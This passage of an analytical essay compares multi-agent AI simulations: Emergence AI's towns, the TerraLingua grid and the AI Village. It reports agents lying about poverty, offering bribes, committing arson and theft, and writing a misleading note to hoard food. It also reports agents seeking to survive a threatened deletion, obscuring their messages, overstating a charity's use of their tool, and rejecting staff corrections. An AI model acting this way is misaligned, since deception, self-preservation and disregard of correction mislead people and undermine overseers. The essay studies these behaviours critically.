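The hunger was simulated, but the agents lied about a ledger that existed and credits that other agents could have kept. If energy had been free, they would have had no reason to beg for it. The company didn't run a town with free energy, though, so it didn't test whether scarcity caused the lying. The models have also certainly read about people who fake poverty, and may have been imitating them. Still, agents inventing a fraud in response to a shortage is much better evidence of unscripted action than agents proposing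 a tax because of their role description.

Agents were less successful at corruption that needed a partner. Grok's agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed trades and no completed bribes across all five towns. In one of the trades, the agent that received the credits later refunded them.

### Bad neighbours

The mixed town gives some evidence that agents changed one another's behaviour. Kade, which ran on Claude, committed no offences in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home and burned the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora, mentioned the fires, and stole from Flora twice.

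Kade's three offences look like retaliation, though Emergence AI takes them as a sign that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. All three were against the arsonist, and Kade committed no others in 4,122 actions. Lovely, the other Claude agent there, committed no offences. On either reading, Kade's behaviour depended on what another agent had done, and nobody had written it into Kade's instructions. Kade's role did tell it to take risks, but it had the same role in the peaceful town.

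Grok's agents changed in the opposite direction, with offences falling from 4.6 percent of their actions in their own town to 0.4 percent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that peaceful neighbours restrained them. But Grok filled all ten roles in its own town and only three in the mixed one, and those three didn't include Anchor's or Flora's. A fair comparison would use the same three roles in both towns.

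### How far to trust the results

The published figures come from one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each town several times with broadly the same outcome, but they make no statistical claims about which model is better. They chose models partly for their low cost, and companies have since released much stronger ones. GPT-5-mini's agents may have died because the model was too weak to manage their supplies.

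Some of the counts are unreliable. One of the company's accounts gives 352 crimes for the mixed town and the other gives 237, and the paper attributes 28 fires to Flora in one place and 56 in another.

The company also has a commercial interest in the subject. Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026) reports that Nitta founded it to build autonomous AI that people can trust. The company's account of the towns ends with a call for formally verified safety systems, and towns that go wrong support that call. This is a reason to want another team to repeat the experiment, though it doesn't mean the results are false.

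The company itself ran a second season, already under way when Nitta spoke to Journal du Net in July. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that the season had seven towns, lasted 16 days and included shocks such as phishing attacks and false information. In one town the agents accepted a false story without checking it and voted to kill another agent. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, in *Нова притеснителна симулация* (2026), adds that Grok's town again ended on the fourth day, after its agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy, which is the closest thing so far to a replication.

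The agents' language also changed. Those running on GPT-5.5 dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while those on Gemini 3.5 Flash began writing wordy messages full of jargon. Nitta told reporters that the agents were clearly trying to be less transparent and that the company didn't know why. When the researchers spread a false report that lawmakers were about to close the agents' world, the agents looked for ways to survive deletion.

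What these findings mean depends on the second season's prompts. In the first season's prompt, the company warned agents that empty talk would use up their energy, and it listed living first when describing their ultimate goal. If the company kept those lines, short messages saved energy, and searching for an escape was close to following orders. The jargon in Gemini's town is harder to explain this way, because it made messages longer.

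### Taking constraints away

Emergence AI changed the model and kept the constraints fixed. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, did the reverse. It used one fairly small DeepSeek model for all its agents, changed the conditions, and ran each version five times.

Twenty agents started on a 50-by-50 grid. Each could see only what was near it, including food, other agents and any messages they had just sent. At each step it took one action, such as moving, giving energy to a neighbour, taking energy from one, or producing a child with a slightly altered copy of its personality. Agents gained energy by reaching food. They died when their energy ran out or after 100 steps, and every prompt included how much energy and time they had left.

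Agents could also write notes, called artifacts. A note could stay on the grid after its author died, and any agent that reached its square could read, edit or destroy it. An agent's private memory was a short text that it rewrote at every step, so notes were the main way for knowledge to outlast the agents that had it.

| Version | What changed | Average steps survived (maximum 3,000) | Notes per agent |
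|---|---|---|---|
| Core | nothing | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No motivation | prompt gave only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Creative | prompt urged agents to be creative | 108 | 9.62 |
| Inert | agents couldn't see existing notes | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| Long memory | agents saw their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 |
| Abundance | plentiful food, and the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 |

The version without motivation, which removed the core prompt's few lines of guidance on what to do with life on the grid, is the most interesting for autonomy. Populations lasted almost as long as in the core version, so the agents evidently didn't need instructions to eat and reproduce. The model had presumably learned from human writing what creatures with an energy level and a lifespan do. But each agent wrote fewer than half as many notes, so much of the culture in the core version depended on that guidance.

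In the creative version, agents followed an instruction at the expense of everything else. They wrote constantly, gathered little food and had almost no children, so a typical population died out after just over one lifetime.

*TerraLingua* concludes that moderate scarcity encourages cooperation, because agents with plenty of food were more aggressive and defended territory. The abundant version differed from the core one in memory as well as food, so the long-memory version, where food was scarce, is a better comparison. Compared with that version, populations with plentiful food were still more aggressive and lasted 419 steps instead of 755. This supports the conclusion, but not strongly, since each version had only five runs and their lengths varied widely.

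The evidence that scarcity helps culture accumulate is weaker. The researchers used another language model to trace which notes built on earlier ones. The longest chain averaged 175 notes in the core version and 102 with abundant food, but the core populations lasted four times as long, so the chains grew faster when food was abundant.

Populations survived longest when the notes were hidden, perhaps because the agents had less to read and think about. But these agents shared less knowledge, divided up work less, and were more aggressive than in any other version. Being able to read what earlier agents had written seems to have made cooperation easier, though it wasn't an instruction to cooperate.

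### Notes without power

All the rules that agents wrote on the grid were merely stated, because a note could only be read. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) describes a note called Energy Sharing Hub as a tool for distributing energy. According to its text, readers could activate it to transfer 10 energy, but there was nothing to activate. A note called the energy sharing portal was more useful because its instructions were to use the "give" action, which the program supported.

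Late in one run, an agent left a note called Command Beacon that ordered all agents to report to a certain square and threatened those who refused. In other notes, agents replied that mandates were outdated and that agents should seek their own goals. Nobody assigned either side its position, and the exchange lasted about 200 steps, longer than any agent could live. But the notes alone don't show whether any agent obeyed the order or changed plans because of the reply. Training alone could also lead a model to write a manifesto about freedom as soon as it read a command.

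A misleading note is stronger evidence because it had a practical purpose. One agent wrote a warning that there was little food to the south. In its private reasoning, the agent wrote that it hoped to keep others away and have a clear path to the food. This resembles the false pleas of poverty in Emergence AI's towns. The two projects used different models and rules, and in both, agents that were short of something lied to get it.

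Outright theft was rare on the grid, even though taking energy was an ordinary action and agents often had the chance. *TerraLingua* attributes the rarity to training that makes models cooperative. Emergence AI banned theft, yet some of its towns had plenty of crime. The two projects used different models, so the comparison proves little, but it suggests that a stated ban may matter less than the characters people ask agents to play.

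### When agents choose the goal

The AI Village, where Adam steered the agents' party to a park, is less controlled than either of these worlds, but every few weeks its agents choose their own goals. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The Village started with four agents working two hours a day and has grown to 27 working eight hours. Staff set most of the goals, such as opening merchandise stores or reducing global poverty, and each lasts one to three weeks.

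An assigned goal set the agents' subject but did not determine what they did with it. When staff gave them a tool for asking humans to do physical tasks and invited ideas, one agent suggested a scavenger hunt. The others praised each suggestion and added to it. Within five minutes the plan included time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors and events in 24 time zones. During the poverty project, the charity Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded it as proof that their benefits checker was useful, and later told other organisations that Heifer's teams were using the checker for more than 100 million people.

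Nobody at the Village asked for this. Kozobarich compares it with an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents expanded a 200-word constitution to nearly 10,000 words and spent more time on procedure than on policy. Claude's agents, which added 32 articles in 15 days, may have had the same habit. The habit appears under three different sets of rules, so it probably comes from training and from agents encouraging one another.

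Kozobarich says much less about the goals agents chose themselves, which ranged from philosophical conversations with humans to a bot that fetches NASA's picture of the day. A model might suggest projects like these to anyone who asked for ideas. Staff also decide when the free period starts and ends. Kozobarich doesn't report any agent that kept to its own project after staff had assigned a new goal, or compare how agents behaved in free periods and in periods with assigned goals.

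Sometimes agents stopped working. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept saying it would make progress, then quit 80 minutes early. It may have stopped because its sessions were short and kept breaking for technical reasons, or because Village agents tend to stop when another agent announces that it is finishing for the day, so quitting doesn't establish that it disliked the job. The Village added an automatic reminder for idle agents, and Sonnet went back to work after repeated nudges. Its operational autonomy depended on repeated prompts, much as an OpenClaw agent's depends on the heartbeat.

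Agents usually accept corrections from people, but not always. In one case, they spent a day searching for a document they had imagined. When staff told them it didn't exist, they took this for gaslighting, and one agent later wrote a history that praised the group for trusting its shared experience over official statements. In another case, the agents voted Claude Code out of a game after it had a technical failure. An administrator explained the next day that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had falsely claimed platform issues.

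These are the clearest examples in any of the three projects of agents going against the people in charge. They show that a group of agents can reach a conclusion that differs from what staff tell it, though staff could still have stopped or reset the agents. The imagined document also shows that a group can hold to a view for bad reasons, since the agents treated logs of their searches for it as proof that it existed.
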